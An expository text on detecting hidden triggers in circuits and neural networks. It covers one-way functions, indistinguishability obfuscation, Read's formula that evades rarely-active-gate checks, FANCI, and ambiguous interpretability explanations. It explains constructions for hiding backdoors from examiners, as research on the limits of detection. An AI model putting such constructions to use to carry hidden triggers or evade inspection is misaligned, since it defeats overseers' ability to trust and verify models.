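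Other solvers also depend on recognising structure. For *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, a coding agent wrote a separate solver for each of 189 families of formulas. These solvers were about five times faster on average than the best general one, including the time to check their answers. Many of them reconstruct the problem behind the formula. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting rows. But on one family, the specialised solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the general one because a single test formula had renamed variables and reordered clauses. The agent had seen no such formula while writing the solver. On other families the specialised solvers worked well on shuffled formulas, so renaming and reordering stop hiding a formula's structure once a solver is written to handle them.

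Suppose someone rewrites a circuit so thoroughly that none of its internal signals survive, as with the two circuits for majority. Random inputs then produce no candidate pairs except the outputs themselves, so the tool has nothing to merge and the solver has to tackle the whole miter at once. The miter may still be easy to solve, but the usual reason for expecting this no longer applies.

If someone instead adds a trigger to a clean circuit and leaves the rest alone, the two circuits are almost identical. Sweeping merges all the gates they share and isolates the addition. To hide a trigger from this kind of comparison, an attacker must also disguise the rest of the circuit.

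Chip designers also have a reference to compare against, which examiners of neural networks usually lack, and they mostly look for accidental mistakes. Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues also tested their method on faulty multipliers, and it found a difference in 0.05 seconds on average. But they kept only faults that random inputs could expose, so we can't infer from this result how the method would do on a rare trigger.

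### Hard instances made on purpose

Someone hiding a trigger needs a way to produce a circuit that is hard to analyse. Worst-case hardness does not guarantee one, because a problem can be hard in the worst case and easy on average. An artificial example is the problem of deciding, for a string of 2n bits, whether the first n bits are all 0 and the other n bits describe a satisfiable formula. This problem is NP-complete, because putting n zeros in front of any n-bit formula turns it into an instance. Yet a procedure that always answers "no" is wrong on at most one string in 2^n, which is less than one in a million for n = 20.

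Hiding a trigger requires average-case hardness, meaning that no efficient method should succeed on typical instances from the process that generates them. That process must also produce each hard instance together with its solution, so that whoever plants the trigger knows it. Random formulas may be hard enough, since solvers do badly on them, but someone who writes one down doesn't know a satisfying assignment either.

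It is also not enough for current solvers to fail. Chip companies that send their designs to outside factories sometimes lock the designs so that the chips work properly only with a secret key. One scheme, Full-Lock, inserts a network of switches that puts N signals in an order set by the key and may also invert some of them. Its designers chose a structure that slows satisfiability solvers, and N signals have N! possible orders, or about 10^89 for 64 signals.

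McDaniel, Zuzak and Srivastava (2024) observed in *Removal of SAT-Hard Instances in Logic Obfuscation Through Inference of Functionality* that flipping one input of this network flips exactly one of its outputs. Someone who could feed inputs to the network directly would need only N + 1 queries to learn the whole arrangement, or 65 for 64 signals. An attacker can't normally do that, but the rest of the circuit is visible, and the paper shows how to infer much of the same information from the inputs and outputs of a working chip. Because Full-Lock was hard for one kind of algorithm but easy for another, a claim that hidden triggers are hard to find has to cover every efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

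### One-way functions and the password file

A one-way function meets these requirements. It is easy to compute, but no efficient method can invert it on typical outputs. More exactly, choose an n-bit input x at random and give an algorithm A only the value f(x). A succeeds if it finds any input with the same value, whether or not it is x. The function f is one-way if, for every efficient randomised algorithm A and every constant c,

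P(f(A(f(x))) = f(x)) < 1/n^c

once n is large enough. The probability is over the random choice of x and any random choices by A, so this is average-case hardness. Producing a hard instance with a known solution is now easy: choose x and compute f(x).

Computers use this idea to store passwords. The password file contains h(p), where p is the password and h is a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. When someone types x, the computer calculates h(x) and compares it with the stored value y. Someone who steals the file sees y and may also know exactly how h works. The whole check is in plain view:

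C(x) = 1 if h(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

The thief knows that some input makes C output 1, because the owner logs in with it, but does not know which input.

This protects only passwords that are hard to guess. There are 308,915,776 passwords of six lower-case letters, and a computer that tries a billion a second can try them all in about a third of a second. It could not feasibly find a random 128-bit input this way. A trigger based on a hash function needs to be similarly unpredictable, so a common phrase would be a poor choice.

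Suppose a circuit contains C, joined to a clean function by an XOR gate as in the earlier construction. An examiner who reads the gates learns that the circuit compares a hash with a stored value and changes its output when they match. Because the hash function is one-way, the examiner can't work out the trigger, however long they study the circuit. But they have strong reason to suspect that there is one, and they can check whether any given input is the trigger by running C on it.

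If the builder uses a pseudorandom generator, the examiner can't even tell whether the check ever succeeds, despite seeing every gate. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. Let G stretch 128 bits to 256, and let the check ask whether G(x) = y. If the builder chose x first and computed y from it, the circuit has a trigger. If the builder picked y at random from all 256-bit strings, the chance that any x fits is at most 2^−128, since G has only 2^128 possible outputs. An efficient method for telling the two circuits apart would also distinguish G's output from random strings, which is impossible by the definition of a pseudorandom generator.

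As before, they can still remove the suspicious block. Hiding the block itself requires rewriting the whole circuit so that no part stands out. Obfuscation, and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in particular, is meant to do this.

### Solvers against hash functions

Finding an input that produces a given hash is a satisfiability problem, so researchers can test solvers on it. Standard hash functions work in steps, each of which mixes a piece of the message into an internal state. Researchers remove the later steps and see how many steps they can keep before the solver can no longer invert the function.

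Zaikin (2022), in *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer*, inverted reduced versions of MD4 and MD5, two hash functions from the early 1990s. Cube-and-Conquer splits a formula into many smaller cases and gives each to an ordinary solver. It inverted 43 of MD4's 48 steps on a personal computer, beating the 2007 record of 39. But both results rely on extra constraints that fix parts of the internal state to chosen values, which rules out many solutions and makes the remaining ones much easier to find. The idea for these constraints came from a cryptographer, Hans Dobbertin, not from a solver. They don't work for MD5, where Zaikin inverted 28 of 64 steps, the same number that others had reached for a single hash in 2012.

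SHA-256, a newer function in wide use, has been harder to invert. According to a table in Wain (2026), *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, solvers have reached at most 19 of its 64 steps, and only for the function's core without the standard rules for formatting a message. Algebraic methods designed for SHA-256 have reached 20.

These numbers slightly overstate the solvers' ability, because the first 16 steps are easier to attack. Each of those steps takes in a new piece of the message, which the attacker can choose freely to control the state. From step 17 onwards, SHA-256 computes each new piece from four earlier ones, so the attacker has to satisfy constraints that tie the whole message together. The solvers' record is three steps past that point. Wain also lists attacks on as many as 47 steps, but these are only theoretical because they would take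 far too long to run.

Attacks that find collisions, meaning two inputs with the same hash, get further than inversion attacks. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) puts the record for SHA-256 at 31 steps. Finding a collision is easier because the attacker chooses both inputs instead of matching a hash that someone else has fixed. Inversion is the relevant attack for a trigger hidden behind a hash, and Zaikin considers it unrealistic to invert MD4 or MD5 in full, even though practical collision attacks exist for both.

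### An unproved assumption

The failure of all these attacks is evidence that SHA-256 is hard to invert, but nobody has proved that it is, or that one-way functions exist at all. SHA-256 cannot strictly be a one-way function under the definition above, because its output has a fixed length and the definition is about what happens as n grows. In practice, cryptographers treat it as one-way at that length.

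The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Deciding whether an efficiently computable function maps some input with given first bits to the value y is a problem in NP. If P equalled NP, the same bit-by-bit search that finds a trigger could therefore efficiently invert any such function, and one-way functions could not exist.

Nobody knows whether the converse holds. P ≠ NP means only that every efficient method fails on some instances of an NP-complete problem. Those instances might be so rare that nobody comes across one, or they might be common but impossible to generate together with their solutions. In either case, anyone with the right algorithm could still recover the passwords from a password file, even though P ≠ NP.

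## What it means to obfuscate a circuit

An obfuscator is a program that makes a circuit hard to understand without changing the function it computes. Someone who has put a trigger behind a hash check would need an obfuscator to hide the check itself.

For decades, software companies have sold obfuscation tools that rename variables, rearrange instructions and change how a program uses memory. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that these tools carry no formal guarantee and that people have eventually broken all of them. Proving that a trigger stays hidden requires an exact definition of "hard to understand", and the most natural definition is too strong.

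### The virtual black box

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2001) defines an obfuscator O by three conditions. The circuit O(C) must compute the same function as the circuit C. Its size must be at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C and p is a fixed polynomial. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that reading it is no more useful than running it.

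To make the last condition exact, let A be any efficient algorithm that reads the obfuscated circuit and outputs one bit, such as a verdict on whether the circuit has a trigger. There must be another efficient algorithm S that never sees a circuit, can only run C on inputs of its choice, and outputs 1 almost exactly as often:

|P(A(O(C)) = 1) − P(S^C = 1)| ≤ α(|C|)

Here S^C means S with black-box access to C, and α is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c.

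The restriction to one bit matters because if A could output a whole circuit, it could copy O(C), and S could match this only by working out a circuit from queries. S can do so for some functions, but for most interesting ones queries don't reveal enough. Circuits made of XOR gates are a case where they do. As explained earlier, n + 1 queries reveal the whole function such a circuit computes, so an obfuscator can make those queries and write down a standard circuit for that function.

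If every circuit could be obfuscated into a virtual black box, white-box access to a model would give an examiner no advantage over black-box access in answering any yes-or-no question about it. A trigger that random testing can't find would also stay hidden from someone who reads every gate.

### Why no obfuscator can do this for every circuit

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator meets this definition for all circuits. Their proof uses the fact that one program can be an input to another.

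Let α and β be two random strings of k bits each. Let C be a program that outputs β on the input α and a string of zeros on every other input. Let D be a program that takes a program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise. Someone who has the code of both can run D on C and get 1. This still works if both programs are obfuscated, because obfuscation doesn't change what they compute. If C were replaced by a program Z that always outputs zeros, D would output 0 unless β happened to be all zeros, which is unlikely.

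Someone with only black-box access cannot tell C from Z, because they have no code for C to feed to D. They could guess α, or write a program that happens to output β on α, but for k = 128 even 10^18 queries would succeed with probability below 10^−20. An obfuscated pair of programs therefore reveals a bit that black-box access does not. Combining C and D into one program, with an extra input bit that selects between them, extends the argument to a single program.

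Circuits need one more idea, because a circuit has a fixed number of input bits and the obfuscated version of C may be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues solve this with encryption. Their modified D does three things:

- It gives out the bits of α in encrypted form.
- It accepts two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, and returns the gate's output in encrypted form.
- It reveals α to anyone who supplies the bits of β in encrypted form.

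Someone who can see the gates of C can use D to evaluate them one at a time on encrypted values. This produces an encryption of C(α), which is β, and D returns α when given that encryption. Running the circuit on α then shows that it is C and not Z. Without the gates, this evaluation is impossible, and the encryption keeps α secret.

The encryption requires one-way functions, but the conclusion holds without assuming that they exist. An efficient obfuscator of this kind would itself provide a one-way function, so assuming that such an obfuscator exists is enough to reach a contradiction.

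Several other weaker definitions are also impossible to meet. If one-way functions exist, some circuits contain a secret that black-box queries reveal nothing useful about, yet anyone given any equivalent circuit can efficiently recover the entire original description, including the secret. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time must fail on these circuits. Barak and colleagues extend the result to obfuscators that have a small probability of error on each input. Under standard assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the result also covers constant-depth circuits of threshold gates.

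Barak and colleagues' impossibility proof offers little help to an examiner looking for triggers, because its functions are contrived to respond to their own code, which a backdoor has no need to do. The simplest trigger mechanism is a point function, which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. According to Canetti and colleagues, point functions were among the few things cryptographers could obfuscate in the decade after that proof. The password check works on the same principle, since it hides the one input it accepts.

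### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker definition that their proof does not rule out. This definition relies on computational indistinguishability. Two random processes that output strings are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A, the probability that A outputs 1 when given a string from one process differs only negligibly from the probability when given a string from the other. For example, the output of a pseudorandom generator is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random string.

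An indistinguishability obfuscator has to preserve the function and keep the size polynomial, as before. Instead of the virtual black box, it must satisfy the following condition for every efficient algorithm A and any two equivalent circuits C1 and C2 of the same size k:

|P(A(O(C1)) = 1) − P(A(O(C2)) = 1)| ≤ α(k)

The pair circuit and the flip circuit both compute majority, but the pair circuit has five gates and the flip circuit has four. Adding an idle gate to the flip circuit makes them the same size. An indistinguishability obfuscator would then turn each into a random circuit for majority, and the result would not reveal which of the two it came from. Strictly, the guarantee is meaningful only for large circuits, but the idea is the same.

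Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) hides only what distinguishes a circuit from others of the same size that compute the same function. If a secret can be recovered from every such circuit, it can also be recovered from the obfuscated one. The impossibility proof therefore doesn't rule out iO, because the proof relies on a function whose secret can be recovered from any code that computes it.

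Barak and colleagues showed that iO is, in a sense, as good as any obfuscation can be. Suppose O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator and O′ is any other method of disguising circuits, however slow, whose output size depends only on the size of its input. If we add idle gates to C until it is as large as O′(C), the padded circuit and O′(C) are equivalent and equal in size, so applying O to either gives indistinguishable results. Anything an efficient test can detect in the obfuscated padded circuit, it could therefore also detect from O′(C) by first applying O. So if some O′ makes a clean circuit and a backdoored one indistinguishable, an attacker with iO can do the same by padding both circuits and applying O, without having to devise O′.

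The same property limits watermarking, in which a software vendor marks each copy of a program to show who bought it. If the mark does not affect what the program computes, applying iO must destroy it at least some of the time, because otherwise a test for the mark would distinguish the obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits. Barak and colleagues suggest that a vendor might instead change the program's output on one random input and use an obfuscator to hide the change, which technically makes the watermark a backdoor.

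### Canonical forms and simplification

iO is easy to achieve with unlimited computing time. The obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order of their descriptions and replaces C with the first one that computes the same function. This replacement is a canonical form, meaning that it depends only on the function and the size. Any two equivalent circuits of equal size therefore become the same circuit, so no test can reveal which of them was the original.

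Searching the list takes exponential time, but if P equalled NP, the canonical circuit could be found efficiently. Checking whether two circuits are equivalent would then be efficient. That would put the following question in NP, since a suitable circuit is a certificate for "yes": does some circuit of the right size begin with a given string of bits and compute the same function as C? The question could therefore be answered efficiently too. Repeating it while extending the string one bit at a time would produce the canonical circuit, just as the earlier search produced a trigger.

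iO exists if P = NP, as Canetti and colleagues point out. But in that case it would not hide triggers, because an examiner with the clean circuit could efficiently find any input on which the two circuits differ. Hiding a trigger therefore requires a source of computational hardness in addition to iO, such as one-way functions.

Canonical forms would also be ideal for an examiner, who could convert a suspect circuit to canonical form and so remove any disguise its builder had given it. A more modest plan is to simplify the circuit as far as possible before reading it, but finding the simplest form is also hard. Every unsatisfiable formula simplifies to the constant 0, so an algorithm that always found the smallest equivalent formula would decide satisfiability.

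Minimisation is probably harder still. The decision problem is whether a given formula has an equivalent of at most a given length. Checking a candidate means deciding whether it is equivalent to the original, which is itself coNP-complete. The full problem is therefore whether there exists a short formula that agrees with the original for all inputs. Problems of this "there exists, for all" form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains both NP and coNP. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved in 2008 that formula minimisation is complete for this class, under reductions that may use the answers to several minimisation questions instead of one. Even a perfect satisfiability solver would probably not be enough to solve it efficiently.

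Chip designers routinely simplify circuits with methods that don't guarantee the smallest result, and an examiner could do the same. This might well expose a badly hidden trigger. It cannot help against iO, because simplifying a circuit and then inspecting it is an efficient test, and by definition no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two equivalent circuits.

### From equivalent circuits to circuits with a trigger

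A clean circuit f and a backdoored circuit f* are not equivalent, so the definition of iO does not apply to them directly. Boyle, Chung and Pass (2014) prove in *On Extractability Obfuscation* that if two circuits differ on only a few inputs, any efficient test that distinguishes their iO-obfuscated versions can be turned into an efficient search for an input on which the circuits differ. Both the test and the search may have access to the two original circuits.

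Suppose that f and f* differ only on an unknown input x*, and that a test T distinguishes O(f) from O(f*). We can then use T to find x* by binary search. Let h be a hybrid circuit that behaves like f* on the first half of all inputs and like f on the second half. If x* lies in the first half, h is equivalent to f*. If x* lies in the second half, h is equivalent to f. By the definition of iO, T cannot distinguish O(h) from the obfuscation of the circuit h is equivalent to, so it must distinguish O(h) from the obfuscation of the other circuit. By running T many times on fresh obfuscations, we can tell which circuit h is equivalent to, and therefore which half contains x*. We then divide that half in the same way. All the circuits must be padded to the same size.

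For example, let the inputs have three bits and let x* be 101:

| Step | Hybrid behaves like f* on | T distinguishes the hybrid from | Inputs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 to 011 | f* | 100 to 111 |
| 2 | 000 to 101 | the hybrid of step 1 | 100 to 101 |
| 3 | 000 to 100 | the hybrid of step 2 | 101 |

A 128-bit trigger takes 128 steps. If the probability that T outputs 1 is ten percentage points higher on one circuit than on the other, running T ten thousand times on each typically measures this gap to within about one point, so each step is feasible.

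If f and f* differ on several inputs, the hybrid may not be equivalent to either, and T's advantage may be split between the two halves. If it halved at every step, an advantage of 10% would fall below one in a million after 17 steps. Boyle and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping track of the advantage per differing input. Suppose a range of inputs contains d differing inputs and T has advantage ε on it. Dividing the range splits both numbers:

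ε = ε1 + ε2 and d = d1 + d2

At least one half must then have an advantage of at least ε/d per differing input, apart from negligible losses. With an advantage of 10% and ten differing inputs, some path through the search keeps an advantage of about 1% or more down to a single input. The search follows every half on which T's advantage stays above a threshold set well below ε/d. A half with no differing inputs gives T only a negligible advantage, so the search drops it, and at most d ranges survive at any step. If d is unknown, the search can start with a small guess and keep raising it.

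This method requires the number of differing inputs to be at most polynomial. With more, T's advantage might be divided among so many inputs that each contributed only a negligible amount, and no path would lead to a detectable difference. Boyle and colleagues left open whether another method works in that case.

The theorem's contrapositive gives a condition under which an attacker can hide a trigger. If no efficient algorithm can find the trigger from the unobfuscated circuits f and f*, then no efficient test can distinguish O(f) from O(f*). A hash check meets this condition if its trigger is random and the hash is one-way. The check must also accept only a few inputs. A hash that shortens 512 bits to 256 would not qualify, because a typical output value has about 2^256 inputs.

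For the pseudorandom generator G described earlier, which stretches 128 bits to 256, plain iO is enough. Let

f_y = f XOR (1 if G(x) = y, and 0 otherwise).

As before, f_y has a trigger if y is an output of G and almost certainly has none if y is random. No efficient test can tell these cases apart. When y is random, f_y is almost certainly equivalent to f, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable once f is padded to the size of f_y. The obfuscated clean circuit is therefore indistinguishable from the obfuscated backdoored one, even to someone who has f itself.

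Both arguments compare one obfuscated circuit with another, not with an ordinary one, so an examiner may still notice that someone has obfuscated a model and refuse to trust it for that reason. The arguments also apply only to static screening, but Christiano and colleagues use iO in a different way to show that runtime detection can also fail for general circuits.

### What iO rests on and what it costs

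For years nobody knew whether iO was possible for all circuits. The first candidate appeared in 2013. Like other early constructions, it kept the program's sequence of instructions and used algebra to hide what each instruction did. The security proofs were incomplete, and cryptographers found attacks on many of the constructions. Jain, Lin and Sahai write in a survey of this work that all earlier mathematical approaches relied on new and unproven assumptions, many of which turned out to be false.

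In 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai gave the first construction whose security follows from well-studied assumptions. There were four at first, and they later managed without one of them, known as learning with errors. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Studied Assumptions*, a thesis on this construction, states the three that remain:

- Learning parity with noise: random linear equations in secret numbers, modulo a prime, look random if a small fraction of them contain errors.
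- A very simple pseudorandom generator: each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits, yet n input bits produce n^(1+τ) output bits for some constant τ > 0.
- The decision linear assumption, which concerns certain algebraic groups: given g, u, v, u^a and v^b for unknown exponents a and b, no efficient test distinguishes g^(a+b) from a random element of the group.

The proof requires each of these assumptions to hold against attackers with subexponential running time, while the usual definition allows attackers only polynomial time. No one has proved any of the three, and a large quantum computer could break the last one by computing discrete logarithms. Still, cryptographers had studied all of them for other purposes before anyone used them for iO, so the case for iO is much stronger than it was before 2021.

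In newer constructions, including this one, the obfuscated program is a compressed store of scrambled programs, each of which works for only one input. To run it, the user unpacks the scrambled program for the chosen input and runs that. In the 2025 version of their paper, Canetti and colleagues say that this takes a prohibitive amount of time and space, and they call general-purpose obfuscation "a purely theoretical primitive".

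The definition permits such overhead because it requires only that growth be polynomial. An obfuscator whose output grew with the cube of the original circuit's size would still count as efficient, even though it would turn a million gates into 10^18. The proofs therefore show that hidden triggers are possible in principle, under these assumptions, but they don't provide a practical way to hide one in a large neural network. A method practical enough to use would need its own argument for why it is secure.

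### Obfuscation by local rewriting

Canetti and colleagues propose a much cheaper method, which makes a very large number of small random changes to a circuit, each of which preserves its function. It works on reversible circuits, in which the number of wires stays the same throughout and every gate can be undone. Their gates change one wire according to the values on two others. For example, a gate might replace a with

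a XOR (b AND c).

Applying this gate twice restores a, so inserting two adjacent copies anywhere in a circuit changes nothing. A single change of this kind is easy to undo, but the hope is that enough random changes will leave no usable trace of the circuit's original structure, much as a gas loses all trace of its initial arrangement as it reaches thermal equilibrium. Any ordinary circuit can be converted to a reversible one with only a constant-factor increase in size.

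The obfuscated circuit would have the same number of wires as the reversible one and on the order of κm gates, where m is the original number of gates and κ is a security parameter that sets how hard an attack should be. With κ = 128, a million gates would become some constant multiple of 128 million. This increase is large, but far smaller than in the constructions with security proofs.

The evidence for its security is weaker. Canetti and colleagues first consider the easier task of obfuscating random circuits of limited length, and give only informal arguments that local changes achieve it. They then prove that a method for this task would give iO for all circuits if a new assumption holds. The assumption is related to Timothy Gowers's conjecture that random reversible circuits compute functions that look random.

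Suppose we cut a circuit into two parts, C1 and C2. We add a random circuit R to the end of C1 and its reverse to the start of C2, so that the additions cancel. We then replace each extended part with a long random circuit that computes the same function. The new assumption is that the result is indistinguishable from a long random circuit equivalent to the whole original circuit. If so, nobody can tell where the cut was, and a long circuit can be obfuscated piece by piece.

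Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false. Refuting it in the usual way would require samples from both distributions, but nobody knows how to efficiently generate a random long circuit with a given function. There is no known efficient way even to check whether a reversible circuit leaves every input unchanged. They also note that many attempts to protect programs by scrambling their code have failed, so the lack of a known attack on their proposal is not yet strong evidence that it is secure.

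## Why inspecting a circuit's parts can miss a trigger

The obfuscators with security proofs require too much computation for a large network, but a trigger may escape inspection without one. An examiner who reads a model part by part could naturally flag any part that is almost never active, since a mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger should be inactive the rest of the time. This rule would catch a plain comparison with a stored 128-bit pattern, but it fails on a small formula that Thomas Read found and Christiano and colleagues published.

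### A trigger with no rarely active part

Christiano and colleagues had a defence for decision trees that uses only how the tree handles the given input, and they wanted something similar for Boolean formulas. One idea was to check how unlikely the pattern of inputs reaching each gate would be for a random input, but Read's formula is a counterexample.

The clean function takes n input bits and uses only the last two. For n = 4 it is

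f = x4 AND x3

and the backdoored formula is

f* = (((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2) OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3.

Multiplying out the inner part gives

(x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2 = (x1 AND x2) OR (x4 AND x2)

and multiplying out the rest gives

f* = (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x3)

= (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x4 AND x3).

The middle term can be removed because it is 1 only when x4 AND x3 is already 1. So f* differs from f only on the input 1110, where x1, x2 and x3 are 1 and x4 is 0.

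The original form of f* has six gates. The table shows how many of the 16 possible inputs produce each pattern at each gate.

| Gate | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 = x4 AND x2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| g2 = x1 OR g1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| g3 = g2 AND x2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| g4 = x4 AND x3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| g5 = g3 OR g4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| g6 = g5 AND x3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

No count is below 2, so every gate sees every pattern on at least one input in eight.

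With four input bits the trigger itself is one input in 16, which is hardly rare. But each further input bit adds three more gates of the same kind, and the bound of 1/8 stays where it is while the trigger becomes rarer. For n = 20, the clean function is x20 AND x19, and the trigger is nineteen 1s followed by a 0. Written plainly, the backdoored function is

(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x19) OR (x20 AND x19).

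The long AND is 1 on only one input in 524,288. Suppose the examiner flags any gate that receives some pattern on fewer than one input in a thousand. This rule flags 11 of the 20 gates in the plain version and none of the 54 in Read's version. Raising the threshold above 1/8 would help little, because the rule would then flag even the two-gate circuit for x AND y AND z, where some patterns occur on only one input in eight.

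The trick is that x20 gives every gate an innocent reason to be active. Read's formula computes a running value s, starting from s = x1, and updates it with each bit xk from x2 to x19:

new s = (s OR (x20 AND xk)) AND xk.

When x20 is 1, which is half the time, the new s is simply xk. The running value then doesn't depend on any bit before xk, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at each step. When x20 is 0, the new s is 1 only if s and xk are both 1, so the running value stays at 1 only while every bit so far has been 1. The same gates therefore copy the latest bit when x20 is 1 and check for the trigger when x20 is 0. On the trigger, each OR gate receives a 1 from the running value and a 0 from x20 AND xk. Each gate also receives that pattern on more than one random input in eight, usually because x20 is 1 and xk is 0.

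### What the example refutes

Read's formula defeats the rule that looks at one gate at a time. It needs no cryptographic assumption and uses fewer than three times as many gates as the plain version. But this is only one rule, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence might work if it first rewrote the formula. Multiplying out Read's formula is enough to expose the long AND.

Multiplying out does not work in general, because it can make a formula enormously larger. The AND of twenty brackets of the form (ak OR bk) has 39 gates, but becomes an OR of 1,048,576 terms. An examiner would need a better way to rewrite formulas, but always finding the shortest form is probably harder than satisfiability, as explained earlier. For general circuits, every efficient rule would fail if iO and one-way functions exist, even a rule that rewrites the circuit first. Read's example does not settle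 whether some efficient rewriting would be enough for formulas.

The examiner could also look for pairs of wire values that rarely occur together. In Read's formula for n = 20, the output is 1 while x20 is 0 on only one input in 1,048,576. The 20 inputs and 54 gate outputs make 2,701 pairs, which a computer can monitor easily. But ordinary circuits have many pairs of values that never occur together. In the clean circuit, the output is never 1 while x20 is 0. Random inputs can't prove that a pair never occurs, and deciding whether it can occur is a satisfiability problem. So a static check on pairs would either flag almost every circuit or have to solve hard problems to avoid doing so.

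### Barely influential wires

Chip designers faced a similar problem when they started buying parts of their designs from outside suppliers, who might have hidden backdoors in them. An early test, Unused Circuit Identification, ran test inputs and flagged logic that never affected the result. Other researchers then constructed a class of backdoors that it could not detect. *FANCI* (Waksman, Suozzo and Sethumadhavan, 2013) proposed a test that looks for wires with very little influence as well as those with none.

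The test relies on a number called the control value. For a wire w and one of the inputs it depends on, the control value is the fraction of settings of the other inputs for which flipping this input changes w. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) illustrates it with a multiplexer, a circuit that uses two selection bits to choose one of four data bits as its output. Each data bit matters only when the selection bits point to it, so its control value is 1/4. Each selection bit chooses between two data bits, which differ half the time, so its control value is 1/2. If the circuit also has 64 further selection bits that change the output only when they match a secret key, the control value of each is around 2^−63, so 64 of the circuit's 70 inputs have almost no influence on the output.

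Computing control values exactly would take exponential time, so FANCI estimates them from 32,768 random settings. It then reduces the values for each wire to a single score and flags the wire if the score is too low. Waksman tried four scores: the median, the mean, a requirement that both be low, and triviality, the share of settings on which the wire is 1 (or, equivalently, 0). He ran FANCI on 18 backdoored designs from TrustHub, a public collection of benchmarks. With each of the four scores, it flagged at least one wire from every backdoor. It also wrongly flagged about 8% of the wires in the smallest group of designs, but under 1% in the others. A run took between a few minutes and about an hour.

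These results are good, and with false alarms on 1% of a design, an engineer has a manageable amount of code to read. Waksman expects many of the false alarms to be easy to recognise. For example, the top bit of a large counter rarely changes, and the logic that handles division by zero reacts to a single value. But nobody had designed the benchmark backdoors to evade FANCI, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the test. Later backdoor designs evaded tests of this kind.

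Not all four scores detect Read's formula. Triviality, which is close to the rule of flagging rarely active parts, misses it because every wire in the formula is 1 on at least a quarter of all inputs. In Waksman's experiments, triviality had produced slightly fewer false alarms than the other three. The median detects the formula. For n = 20, flipping any one of x1 to x18 changes the output on only one setting in 524,288, so 18 of the 20 control values are almost zero, and so is their median. In a sample of 32,768 settings, each of those 18 values would usually be measured as exactly zero.

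Rewriting the circuit, even with iO, can't change these 18 values, because the influence of a circuit's inputs on its output depends only on the function. The values reveal the trigger because the clean function ignores x1 to x18. If the clean function used all its inputs, adding a trigger would barely change the values, because changing the output on a single 20-bit input changes each control value by at most one part in 524,288. The test would then have to find something suspicious in the influence of one internal wire on another, which depends on how the circuit is written. Neural networks are usually in this position, since most pixels of an image or words of a text can affect the output for ordinary reasons.

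### Several explanations can fit one network

Interpretability researchers look for a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour, then try to explain what that part does. They call this part a circuit, but "subnetwork" is clearer when the whole network is also a circuit. If an examiner could explain everything a model does in this way, the explanation would have to include any trigger. One obstacle is that the same network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests.

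A network with four hidden ReLUs is enough to show this. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it computes

h1 = ReLU(a − b)

h2 = ReLU(b − a)

h3 = ReLU(a + b)

h4 = ReLU(a + b − 1).

It outputs 1 if h1 + h2 + h3 − 2h4 is more than 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

| a b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
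| 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network computes XOR. To find out which neurons are responsible, an examiner can delete some of them (set their values to 0) and check whether the output stays correct on all four inputs. Of the 16 possible subsets of the hidden neurons, six can each compute XOR on their own. The two smallest are h1 with h2, and h3 with h4, which share no neurons.

These two subnetworks also suggest different explanations of what the network does. One checks whether a is 1 and b is 0, or b is 1 and a is 0. The other checks whether at least one input is 1, then cancels the result if both are. They correspond to the two circuits for XOR that the TU Graz slides prove equivalent. An examiner who started from either explanation and looked for neurons that carry it out would find them, and would have no reason to look for the other explanation.

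Deleting neurons one at a time does not reliably show which ones the network needs. Deleting h4 breaks the network, because nothing then cancels h3 when both inputs are 1. Deleting any other single neuron does not break it. An examiner might conclude that h4 is essential, although h1 and h2 can compute XOR without it.

Suppose the examiner instead goes through the neurons once, permanently deleting each one the network can do without at that point. The result depends on the order. Of the 24 possible orders, 16 leave h3 and h4, six leave h1 and h2, and two leave h1, h2 and h4. In those last two, h4 is still needed when the examiner reaches it and becomes superfluous only when h3 is deleted later.

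We built this network by hand to contain two solutions, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in trained networks. But in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) review experiments in which current methods often identified different subnetworks as important, or found ones that did not reproduce the model's behaviour.

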